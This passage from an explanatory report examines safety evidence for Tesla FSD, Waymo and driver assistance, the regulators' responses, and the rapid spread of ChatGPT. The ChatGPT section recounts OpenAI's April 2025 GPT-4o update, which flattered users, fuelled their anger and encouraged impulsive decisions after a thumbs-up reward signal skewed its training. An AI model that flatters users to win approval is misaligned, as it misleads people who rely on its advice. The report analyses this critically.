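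Tesla's original figure was a ratio. It divided the distance that Teslas using FSD or Autopilot travelled between crashes by the distance the average American vehicle travelled between crashes, and got ten. The ratio shrinks as the two sides become more alike:

1. Counting airbag crashes on both sides, rather than airbag crashes for Tesla and tow-away crashes for everyone else, cuts the ratio to about three. Two other researchers checked this figure for Reuters.
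2. The next correction is for FSD's extra highway miles. In 2021 American interstates carried 26% of miles but had only 10% of crashes, according to Cicchino. The crash rate per mile was therefore about 0.38 times the average on interstates and 1.22 times the average elsewhere. An average driver with FSD's mix of roads, 63% of it highway, would crash at 0.63 × 0.38 + 0.37 × 1.22, or about 0.69 times the usual rate, which cuts the ratio from 3 to about 2.1.
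3. The average Tesla is almost nine years newer than the average American vehicle. If new cars of any make had 30% fewer airbag crashes than the average car, the ratio would fall to about 1.5.

The first correction is measured, but the other two are rough. The second uses all crashes, while airbag crashes may be distributed differently across road types. It also uses the road mix for FSD alone, although the original figure included Autopilot, a highway system, so the true correction could be larger. Nobody has measured the 30% in the third step. After the second step, Tesla's advantage disappears if newer cars and more careful drivers, even without FSD, would crash about half as often as average. This is quite possible, since in Tesla's own filing, hand-driven Teslas with active safety features had about 68% fewer major collisions on arterial roads than hand-driven Teslas without them, though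 the two groups of owners may differ.

In November 2025 Tesla removed Autopilot from the calculation and lowered its claim to seven times safer, or about 85% fewer crashes, but it still compared airbag crashes with tow-away crashes. If the same three corrections applied to the new figure, the ratio would be about 1.1. This estimate is far too crude to show that FSD is no safer than ordinary driving, but it shows how easily the claimed benefit could come from the way the crashes are compared. Tesla also says FSD could save more than 32,000 lives a year, which assumes that FSD-equipped Teslas replace every American vehicle, including freight trucks and motorcycles.

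Some crashes may also be missing from Tesla's data, which its cars send over a cellular connection. If a crash destroys a car's communications, the car may send no report, so the most severe crashes could be the most likely to go uncounted, as two senators pointed out in a June 2026 letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026). Outsiders cannot fill the gap from federal records, because NHTSA does not require carmakers to report how many miles their systems drive.

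All these figures describe the software and an attentive driver together. The distance the car travels before the driver has to intervene is a better guide to the software alone. Former employees told Reuters that screens in a Tesla office in Utah displayed this number, and one said it went "up and down like the stock market" with no consistent improvement. Former employees also described clips in which drivers took over at the last second because FSD had not recognised pedestrians in a crosswalk. Crash statistics don't include near misses like these.

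### What insurers' records show

Insurers can avoid some of the problems with Tesla's comparisons by comparing cars of the same model with and without a system. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organisation of IIHS, holds claims data covering about 85% of private passenger vehicles in the United States. In 2021 it studied Nissan Rogues from the 2017 to 2019 model years, and BMW and Mini cars from 2013 to 2017.

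Owners of Nissan Rogues with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which act only when a crash is imminent, made 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property. Adding ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's driver assistance system, which keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the one ahead, brought no further reduction. HLDI also found fewer claims for BMWs with the emergency features, and no significant extra benefit from driver assistance.

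Claims data could easily miss a real benefit. Most drivers use these systems only occasionally, according to IIHS (2024). If a system prevented 30% of crashes while it was on, and drivers used it for a fifth of their miles, total crashes would fall by only 6%. Claims data also include many low-speed scrapes that a highway system could not prevent.

Jessica Cicchino, the IIHS researcher whose 2024 study appears above, therefore looked for a benefit where it should be easiest to find. From police-reported crashes in 17 states between 2013 and 2022, she selected only the types that driver assistance might prevent, which were running into the car in front and drifting out of the lane. She then examined the ones on interstates and other limited-access roads separately.

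Early results for Nissan looked good. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had 62% fewer rear-end crashes than Rogues with no crash-avoidance features, compared with 49% fewer for Rogues with only collision warning and emergency braking. Rogues with both ProPILOT Assist and lane-departure prevention had 44% fewer lane-departure crashes.

But Cicchino found the same advantage on roads with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less, where drivers have little use for the system because its lane-centring works below 37 miles per hour only behind another vehicle. Something else about these cars or their owners therefore probably explained the difference. Headlights may be one reason, since the gap was widest in the dark and Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have the better of two types. Other IIHS research had found that headlights of that quality cut single-vehicle crashes at night by about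 15%.

For the BMWs, Cicchino excluded rear-end crashes because the cars with driver assistance also had better emergency braking. She found no significant effect on lane departures. A separate study she cites found no meaningful difference in highway crash risk between GM cars with and without Super Cruise. Another researcher adjusted Tesla's Autopilot figures for freeway driving and found a smaller gap than the company had reported. In one study, Cadillac drivers braked hard less often with Super Cruise on than without it in similar conditions. This is some evidence of a safety benefit, but hard braking is only a rough proxy for crashes.

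David Harkey, who runs IIHS, concluded that driver assistance is "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". That is a fair reading of the Nissan and BMW results, but it may not apply to FSD. The cars in those studies were five to eleven years old in 2024, and their systems did much less than FSD does. Cicchino also could not tell whether a system was on when a car crashed. A newer system could be safer, or less safe if it leads drivers to look away more often.

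The evidence for emergency features is much stronger, and it has improved with newer cars. MITRE, a research organisation that pools crash data with carmakers and NHTSA, found nearly 60% fewer rear-end injury crashes among 2021 to 2023 models with automatic emergency braking. In March 2026 HLDI reported on Mazdas from 2015 to 2023, and IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) describes savings that grew as Mazda combined more features and updated them. "Driver assistance" here covers features such as emergency braking and automatic high beams. Carmakers often sell these in the same package as automated steering, so owners can easily credit the steering with preventing crashes that the automatic brakes prevented.

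### Keeping drivers attentive

A driver who supervises a system that rarely makes a mistake has very little to do. IIHS warns that this bores people and gives them a false sense of security, so they stop paying attention. Surveys that Cicchino cites also found that some owners overestimate what their cars can do.

Carmakers can limit the harm with safeguards that check whether the driver is watching the road and intervene if not. IIHS began rating these safeguards in 2024 and gave its lowest grade, "poor", to Autopilot, FSD and nine other systems, Reuters reported. A poor grade means the system is too easy to misuse. It does not establish that drivers using the system crash more, and Cicchino's results do not show an increase in crashes either.

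Stricter safeguards may cost a carmaker customers, since drivers find a system more convenient when it gives them fewer reminders to pay attention. Tesla has given its customers a more aggressive driving mode called "Mad Max". One former labeller told Reuters that after its introduction, cars regularly exceeded speed limits by 20 to 30 miles per hour. Owners may like faster trips, but the higher speeds put pedestrians and other drivers at greater risk.

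### Waymo's driverless cars

Waymo sells rides rather than cars. Its cars have no supervising driver, so its crash record shows how the software drives with much less human help. The company also decides how many cars to run and where, which makes it easier to find a fair comparison.

Waymo's researchers compare its cars' crash rate with that of human drivers in the same cities, adjusted for the types of roads and neighbourhoods the cars cover. They compare the same kinds of crashes, such as those in which airbags deployed. Waymo publishes its results with outside researchers in peer-reviewed journals and acknowledges shortcomings in its data. Reuters found the method considerably more rigorous than Tesla's.

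By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human at the wheel. The company calculated that they had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. At the national injury rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have injured about 210 people over that distance. An 82% reduction would leave Waymo with about 37 injuries. Chance could plausibly move that number up or down by about 12, which would still put the reduction between about 76% and 88%.

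Jang found that empty seats make driverless cars' injury figures look better, and this could affect the figures more than chance does. But even if empty seats had halved Waymo's injury crashes, filling them would raise its rate only from 18% to 36% of the human rate.

Waymo collected the data, chose the baseline and did the calculations, so it had both the motive and the opportunity to make its safety record look good. An independent check by IIHS also found a lower crash rate than for human drivers overall, though not in every city. Waymo's record is therefore good evidence that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the streets where they have driven most, but weaker evidence about any particular new city.

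Waymo's death rate is harder to judge. Even 270 million miles without a death would be barely enough to show that it was no higher than the rate for human drivers. Showing that Waymo's cars kill 20% fewer people would take about 40 times as many miles.

Freeways raise a similar problem. Crashes per mile are rarer on interstates, so Waymo would need to drive about 2.6 times as far there to see as many as on an average road. Those crashes are also more dangerous because of the higher speeds. So far, Waymo has driven mostly on city streets. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure, and the company paused freeway rides nationwide. Waymo says there were no crashes or injuries. A comparison of crash rates could not have revealed the fault, even with a carefully matched baseline.

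### Which products had evidence before scale?

Automatic emergency braking came closest to the ideal order, with safety evidence before widespread adoption. Researchers had published evidence by 2017 that it prevented rear-end crashes, and Nissan made it standard on the Rogue for the 2018 model year. The researchers had cars to study because carmakers had sold it as an option for years.

Driver assistance on highways, by contrast, spread ahead of the evidence on its safety. By the time Cicchino published her study, more than half of new model lines offered it, and she found no convincing benefit. Tesla's FSD had about 800,000 subscriptions before the company began claiming that it was ten times safer, and outsiders still cannot calculate its crash rate.

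Waymo falls in between. It carried its first passengers before anyone could have measured the risk, but injuries are common enough that a modest fleet can produce useful evidence in a few cities. Waymo had this evidence while it still served only a small part of the country, but it had much less evidence about freeways when it expanded onto them.

By the end of September 2026, Tesla's driverless taxis had driven nearly 2 million miles without supervision, 刘 (2026) reports in *特斯拉第三季度净利润下滑43%*, an article for the Chinese business paper National Business Daily. Even if no one had died, that would be too few miles to rule out a death rate more than 100 times that of human drivers. Tesla nevertheless plans to offer unsupervised FSD to owners by next summer, in approved areas and on its newest hardware, Stumpf reports. If 100,000 owners each used it for 10,000 miles a year, they would cover about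 2.7 million miles a day, more than the driverless taxis had driven in total by the end of September.

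## How have regulators treated automated driving already on sale?

Tesla did not need approval to sell FSD in the United States, so regulators have had to learn how it behaves while people are already driving with it. They rely on crash reports, defect investigations and, for driverless cars, state permits.

### What carmakers have to report

In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes involving driver assistance or driverless cars (CollisionWeek, *NHTSA Orders Crash Reporting for ADAS and Automated Driving System Equipped Vehicles*, 2021). The order binds only the companies NHTSA names, which numbered 106 by May 2026. A carmaker must report a crash if driver assistance was on at the time or in the 30 seconds before, and if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag went off, or the crash involved hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other unprotected person. The report is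 due within five days of the carmaker hearing about the crash. Operators of driverless cars must also report crashes after which a vehicle was towed, and they report many less serious ones each month.

NHTSA loosened the order in June 2025. Some people had expected the Trump administration to repeal it, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. Companies no longer have to file a monthly report when they have had no crashes, and operators of driverless cars can leave out crashes in which another vehicle hits theirs and does less than about $1,000 of damage. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the yearly paperwork has fallen from 31,319 hours to 19,208. The agency argues that reports of minor scrapes rarely helped it find defects. This is plausible, since IIHS judged that only about a fifth of the driverless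 crashes it examined would have met the police reporting threshold.

Carmakers still don't have to report a driver assistance crash just because the car was towed, but the federal figures Tesla uses as its benchmark include tow-away crashes. Outsiders therefore can't use the reports to count FSD crashes the same way as other crashes.

The reports also don't include mileage. NHTSA says it designed the order to give early warning of defects, not to compare systems, and that collecting total mileage would change the order's focus and add to the burden. The extra burden looks small, though. NHTSA expects 43 companies to report driver assistance crashes and allows two hours for each report. If each company also spent two hours a month on a mileage figure, that would add 1,032 hours a year, or about 5% more paperwork. Tesla could easily provide the figure because its cars send data back to the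 company. Carmakers whose cars don't would have to estimate, so the figures might not all be comparable.

Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* points out that companies can withhold three parts of a crash report from the public: the software version, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the written account of the crash. NHTSA sees the full report, so the redactions mostly hamper researchers and buyers. The agency says that federal law prevents it from releasing confidential business information, though it will keep reviewing what companies mark as confidential. The software version hardly seems like a trade secret, since owners can read it on the car's screen.

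Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, reports 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in July 2026, the highest monthly figure so far. Four were fatal, and the public had not linked any of them to the software. A year at that pace would bring about 2,800 reports, or three-quarters of the 3,704 that NHTSA expects from all carmakers. Tesla's systems aren't necessarily the most dangerous, because its customers use them heavily and a company with connected cars learns of more crashes. The record could also reflect only growth in use, but nobody can check that without mileage data.

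The order covers only crashes. NHTSA has declined to require reports of near misses, again because of the burden, so a company does not have to report a car that runs a red light without crashing, however often it happens.

### The investigations into FSD

The order worked as an early warning in the poor-visibility case. Four crash reports led NHTSA to open an investigation in October 2024, covering 2.41 million cars. In one of those crashes, a Tesla car killed a pedestrian on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing a better detection system the next day. The reporting deadline runs from when a company learns of a crash, so the delay does not prove that Tesla broke the order, but NHTSA is also examining Tesla's crash reporting, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

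The alleged defect is in the part of FSD that should detect when the cameras' view is poor and alert the driver. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed by March 2026, the warning came just before the crash or not at all. Drivers need that warning because they can't see what the cameras are picking up. Low sun might blind a camera while a driver using a sun visor can see well enough and assumes the camera is working too.

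NHTSA took 17 months to move this investigation to its second stage, an engineering analysis. Over about the same time, FSD subscriptions grew by 60%, from 0.8 million at the end of 2024 to 1.28 million at the end of March 2026. Judging by yearly totals, drivers covered more than 5 billion miles with the software during the first stage. The engineering analysis covers 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal. Electrek reports that NHTSA is looking at six more crashes that may be related.

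Nine known crashes is a small number for a product people use this much, even allowing for Tesla's incomplete records. That isn't enough to show that FSD handles fog worse than human drivers do, but NHTSA doesn't have to prove that. The agency's task is to find defects that pose an unreasonable risk, and a car can have such a defect even if it is safer than average overall.

More than 20 months into its investigation of Tesla, NHTSA sent the company *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July. It asked for Tesla's mileage for every month since July 2024, divided by model and by whether FSD, Autopilot or the driver was in control. About five weeks earlier, the agency had declined to collect this figure from every company. NHTSA could use the mileage to calculate crash rates for FSD and for hand-driven Teslas, though Tesla can ask it to keep the numbers confidential.

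NHTSA also asked for everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". Tesla began dropping radar in 2021 to rely on cameras alone, against its own engineers' advice, according to Electrek. NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system in the nine crashes. The title is suggestive but weak evidence of what Tesla knew until the contents are public.

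Electrek says an engineering analysis usually takes up to 18 months, so this one might end around September 2027, almost three years after the investigation began. If subscriptions keep growing by 67% a year, there will be about 2.9 million by then.

NHTSA's investigation into traffic violations, opened in October 2025, depends more on drivers' own accounts. Of its 58 reports, 44 were complaints sent directly to NHTSA, and 14 came from companies' crash reports and the press. Only 3 of the 44 complaints involved a crash, so the reporting order would have missed the other 41. Drivers described FSD running red lights, turning into oncoming lanes, crossing double yellow lines and going straight from turn-only lanes.

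Several of the red-light incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to investigators that the fault was repeatable. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there. That would be of limited help if the software misreads other intersections, and there is no way to tell from the complaints how many it misreads. NHTSA sent its first detailed questions two months after opening the case. By March 2026 Tesla had received several extensions to its deadline to hand over data, Electrek reports.

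Members of the public can also petition NHTSA to investigate. On 23 September 2026 it received a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis speed in active school zones, with links to three videos. Sixteen days later, with no crashes reported, the agency opened *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), a review covering about 1,000 cars. The review only decides whether to grant the petition, so the quick start commits the agency to little.

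### California's permits and Waymo's freeway rides

California can restrict driverless cars without first finding them defective. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public deployment, and it can narrow a permit after granting it. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) falls outside this system because a human has to supervise it. The state's strictest controls apply to a few thousand driverless cars, while hundreds of thousands of drivers can use FSD without such a permit.

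Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The problems in 2026 came mostly from road works. Waymo described that spring's incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In Phoenix, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into work zones six times |
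| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes |
| 19 May | Waymo restricted freeway driving |
| 8 June | Waymo's safety board decided on a recall |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updated its driverless cars |
| 25 June | Freeway driving began to resume |
| 5 November | Three cars entered a construction closure near Burlingame, California |
| 6 November | A car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles slowing traffic in San Francisco |
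| 11 November | California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |

Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported the return only on 29 July, so it was probably gradual.

Waymo's recall covered 3,871 driving systems. The company found that its software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and sometimes prioritised avoiding other hazards over staying out of one. A software update improved recognition, changed those priorities and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in a construction zone. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered one.

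The recall was complete by the end of June, in that every driverless car had the update. Four months later, three cars drove into another closure. It is easy to verify that a fix has been installed, but finding out whether it works takes more driving past road works, which are rare and vary a great deal. The update also improved the response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. That improvement may not have helped on 6 November, when, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, an officer swerved in front of the Waymo to make it slow down.

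MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the Department of Motor Vehicles restricted both of Waymo's driverless permits, for testing and for deployment. The department acted six days after the Burlingame incident and called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026) says in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the department imposed the restriction because the incursions had continued despite earlier corrective measures. The restriction lasts until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem, and the department has given no timetable.

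Waymo called the episodes largely isolated and said the November construction incident caused no injuries or collisions. Counting the 13 entries in the recall report, there were at least 16. Even if none of them hurt anyone, 16 is too few to be reassuring, because a one-in-six chance of injury on each entry would still produce no injuries about 5% of the time. The record supports even less confidence because the entries were not independent, with seven happening on one day in May. Waymo has much better evidence about injuries on city streets, but it is of little use for judging the risk to workers on foot in a closed freeway lane.

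The order applied only in California, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the other cities where it offered them. It still tests on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so it can check a fix without relying on the software to protect road workers.

State rules like these may become harder to keep. NHTSA calls replacing an "onerous patchwork" of state laws a key principle of its automated vehicle policy. A single national rule would save companies from filing different reports in different states. But if it also displaced state permits without a federal equivalent, regulators would lose the power that stopped Waymo's freeway rides within a week.

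### Approval first in Europe

European driver-assistance rules did not allow everything Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) does, so the company applied under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law. That article lets a national authority make an exception for new technology if test results show that it is at least as safe as the existing rules require. Approval under the article is provisional and covers only that country until the European Commission decides, though other countries can choose to accept it in the meantime.

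The Dutch authority approved Tesla's FSD in April 2026, and nine EU countries allowed it by the third quarter. Tesla had sent the authority crash comparisons that traffic-safety researchers later criticised to Reuters. The approval could still be right, because the legal test is equivalence with existing rules, which an authority can judge from its own trials and the maker's engineering evidence. But the Dutch file is sealed, so outsiders can't tell how much weight the authority gave the disputed figures.

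A few weeks earlier, NHTSA had moved its poor-visibility investigation to the second stage. NHTSA was looking for a particular fault in cars already on American roads, while the Dutch authority was deciding whether to allow the system at all.

Prior approval gave Europe time and an outside reviewer, but it did not produce independent evidence from ordinary use. Tesla's crash figures came from North American drivers, so European authorities could wait partly because Americans were already using the system. By the third quarter, European users had driven only about 100 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would rule out only death rates more than about two and a half times the American average.

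### Lawsuits in place of rules

Where no authority approves a product in advance, the threat of a lawsuit can partly substitute for that approval. A seller that must pay for the harm its product does, including to strangers, has a reason to prevent that harm and to include the expected cost in the price. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over records it would not otherwise publish.

In August 2025, in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Miami jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in Florida involving Autopilot. The jury awarded the victims more than $240 million, and Tesla said it would appeal, according to PBS's *U.S. opens Tesla probe after more crashes*. NHTSA holds the driver fully responsible when driver assistance is on, but the verdict shows that a jury can still assign part of the blame to the company that designed the system.

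Such verdicts push a company towards safety more strongly when they happen more often. If a statistical life is valued at $10 million, a maker that paid one $240 million award for every 24 deaths its system caused would pay roughly the full cost of those deaths. If victims win less often, the maker pays too little and has too weak a reason to improve. Victims may struggle to prove their case because the maker holds much of the evidence and will usually blame the driver.

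Courts are also slow. Six years passed between the crash and the verdict, and by then Tesla's customers were driving billions of miles a year with FSD, a different system from the one on trial. The threat of a lawsuit can affect a company much sooner, but only if the company expects to lose. Liability should work better for driverless taxis, where no supervising driver shares the blame and one company usually owns the cars.

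### Speed, information and use

| Measure | Time taken | What the public learned | Effect on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's poor-visibility investigation | 17 months to the second stage | Nine crashes and gaps in Tesla's records, but no crash rate | Subscriptions rose 60% |
| Waymo's recall | Three weeks from the May incidents to the decision | Dates, number of events, causes and remedy | Freeway rides stopped for about five weeks |
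| California's freeway restriction | Six days from the November incident | The incidents and the condition for returning | Freeway rides stopped in all five markets |
| Dutch approval | Review came before use | The decision, with the file sealed | No customers until approval, then over 100,000 users across the EU |
| *Benavides v. Tesla* | Six years from crash to verdict | A jury's finding of partial responsibility | None obvious |

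The six-day figure makes California look quicker than it was, because Waymo's cars had first entered closed lanes in the state on 18 May, almost six months earlier. Waymo restricted freeway driving the day after those incidents. It could do so because it owned every car and could stop them all at once. Tesla can also change FSD remotely, but disabling it would take away something customers have paid for.

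The poor-visibility investigation may have made FSD safer without reducing its use. But Tesla began its detection update before the investigation opened, so any improvement may owe more to the duty to report the fatal crash.

Waymo's recall report is the most useful of these public records, although it is only four pages long. It lists events that led the company to recognise a defect without a crash, and it explains what the company changed. FSD has no comparable public record of near misses, and the crash-reporting order in its present form will not create one.

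NHTSA plans to turn that order into a permanent regulation, and the public could comment on its scope when the rule is proposed. If the rule also required companies to report monthly mileage, outsiders could begin to calculate crash rates for FSD, though they would still need a fair comparison with other driving. NHTSA already asked Tesla for monthly mileage in its July letter.

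## What happened when chatbots spread before their harms were studied?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without having to meet a safety standard or get a regulator's approval. A year later it had 100 million weekly users. By October 2025 it had more than 800 million, according to figures that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave on stage and Willison recorded in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (2025). In September 2026 the company counted 1.2 billion, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), though that total covers all its products.

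Between late 2023 and October 2025, the number of ChatGPT users doubled about every eight months. If a two-year study of its effects had started in November 2023, ChatGPT would have had about eight times as many users by the time the results were published. Growth has since slowed to roughly 50% a year, and CTV News reports that OpenAI passed 1 billion users later than it had hoped because rivals were catching up.

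Most ChatGPT users pay nothing. Early in 2026 OpenAI had more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million subscribers, or about one subscriber for every 18 users. Use on this scale shows that people find ChatGPT useful enough to keep opening, but it is weak evidence of what they would pay for it.

### What people use it for

The best evidence on chatbot use comes from *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 working paper by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, a group of OpenAI staff and outside economists. They used software to sort a large sample of conversations by topic without anyone reading them. Nearly 80% of the conversations were requests for practical guidance, information or help with writing, and by mid-2025 more than 70% of messages were unrelated to paid work.

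About 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, and 5.7% concerned health, fitness, beauty or self-care. People were sending about 18 billion messages a week, so these small shares come to roughly 340 million and 1 billion messages a week. The study counts messages rather than people, so it can't show whether many users have occasional emotional conversations or a few have them often. It also excluded anyone who had given an age under 18, the group that lawmakers worry about most.

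Early ChatGPT users were mostly men, but the gender gap narrowed sharply as the product spread. Any safety record from the first year would therefore have covered a different population from today's.

### A model trained to please

Companies train chatbots on users' reactions, so people can influence a chatbot more directly than by buying or refusing it. This went wrong in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

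Late in training, a model writes answers to prompts, and a set of reward signals scores them. Training makes the model more likely to write answers like the ones that scored well. The signals measure qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

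Suppose a user describes a bad business plan. The main signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering answer three points higher. If ratings make up 10% of the total score, the honest answer wins by 0.9 to 0.3. If they make up 30%, the flattering answer wins by 0.9 to 0.7, even if nobody decided that the model should flatter people.

OpenAI's checks before launch did not catch the problem. The model did well on standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations that could delay a launch measured sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Safety tests focused on what a malicious user might do rather than on how the model might harm a vulnerable user. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and those users liked it.

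The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the new training signal. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up ratings will do well in a test that counts them. Some expert testers, who were not relying on the ratings, felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

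OpenAI finished rolling out the flattering model on 25 April, tried to limit the damage with new instructions to the model on the night of 27 April, and began restoring the old version the next day. That was fast compared with a car recall, but ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, so even four days meant more than 5 million user-years of exposure. Nobody has published an estimate of how many people the model harmed.

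In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the model's sycophancy to putting too much weight on short-term feedback. It has since promised to treat problems with model behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also acknowledged that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year before. These admissions are useful, but outsiders can't check whether the new process works.

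### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and most people lost access to the older model. Users protested within hours under the hashtag #keep4o, and some described the loss as a bereavement. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* cites a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose author credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. On 8 August Altman said that paying customers would get GPT-4o back, and on 12 August he promised "plenty of notice" before any later removal (Willison, 2025).

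| Date | What happened to GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI releases it |
| 25 to 28 April 2025 | OpenAI ships the flattering update and starts to withdraw it |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 replaces it |
| 12 August 2025 | It is back for all paying users |
| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI announces its retirement from ChatGPT |
| 13 February 2026 | It leaves ChatGPT |
| 14 January 2027 | Planned removal from the service for outside developers |

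How many people were attached to the model is hard to say. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, coded 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% expressed reliance on it for work or other tasks. But the posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who write under a protest hashtag are not typical users. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026, so the campaign was more than a week's outburst. (Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller sibling of the model in dispute, to classify them.)

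In September 2025, OpenAI also changed ChatGPT so that it could switch from the restored model, or any other the user had picked, when a conversation turned to a sensitive or emotional subject. Wu reports that the company had described GPT-5 as less prone than GPT-4o to "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance". It therefore regarded users' attachment as at least partly a safety problem.

Yet OpenAI (2026) gave reasons other than safety for finally retiring GPT-4o. It said that newer models had taken on the qualities people missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That share understates the model's popularity among people who could use it, because only paying customers had the choice. If the 0.1% referred to all 900 million weekly users, it would be 900,000 people, or nearly 2% of subscribers. The true number is probably lower, since fewer people use ChatGPT on any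 given day than in a week.

OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 15 days' notice before removing GPT-4o. Campaigners accused the company of breaking a promise, and *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people trying to recreate the model. The campaign was still going in October 2026, when, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a supporter asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so that people could run it without the company. OpenAI still offers GPT-4o to developers, but will stop in January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

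Users complained that newer GPT models were cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), which compared generations of these models, disputes the claim that the later ones had become less empathetic. If that is right, many people missed a familiar manner rather than empathy in general. This explanation works less well for those who had built their jobs around GPT-4o and complained that its replacement did the work worse.

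None of this shows that GPT-4o harmed the people who wanted it back. Their distress at losing it could be a sign of dependence, but people also grieve for things that were good for them.

### Does heavy use make people lonelier?

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran one of the largest experiments on chatbots' possible harms. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more expressive one, and to have conversations that were personal, impersonal or on any topic. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that damages a person's life.

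People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, with more problematic use and less contact with other people. These results held after the researchers adjusted for each person's scores at the start. But participants chose how much to use it, and their averages ranged from about 1 minute a day to nearly 28. People who became lonelier for other reasons may have talked to ChatGPT more.

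On average, participants finished slightly less lonely than they started, but they also socialised slightly less. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT contributed to either change. They mention holidays and the season as other possible causes.

The experiment provides stronger evidence about the conditions it assigned at random, and the differences between those were small. Voice users finished about 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than text users on a scale from 1 to 4. Even this comparison is weaker than it looks, because the researchers adjusted for time spent, and voice users chose to spend more time. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones, so "emotional use" is probably too broad a category to call harmful or harmless.

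The trial also provides little evidence about companion chatbots. More than 70% of participants had never used one, and participants chatted for an average of about five minutes a day. Those who had used companions before showed more dependence at the end. With fewer than 1,000 people over four weeks, the trial was far too small to detect rare, serious harms.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) studied heavier users over a much longer period. It surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI, a site where people talk to chatbots that play characters, and surveyed them again about a year later, which is long enough to detect harms that develop too slowly to appear in 28 days. Sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with other humans.

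However, only 439 people answered the second survey. If people who had recovered from a bad period left the site and ignored the email, those who remained would look worse than the whole group. If the people in most trouble stopped answering, the study would miss the worst outcomes. The study used a standard statistical correction for dropout, but it depends on assumptions about why people leave. Some people may also have turned to the chatbot because their friendships were already fading. Still, the study and the OpenAI–MIT trial had similar findings on human contact, which makes the concern harder to dismiss.

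About a quarter of those who answered, 108 people, had stopped using chatbots altogether. For some, at least, the attachment was not permanent.

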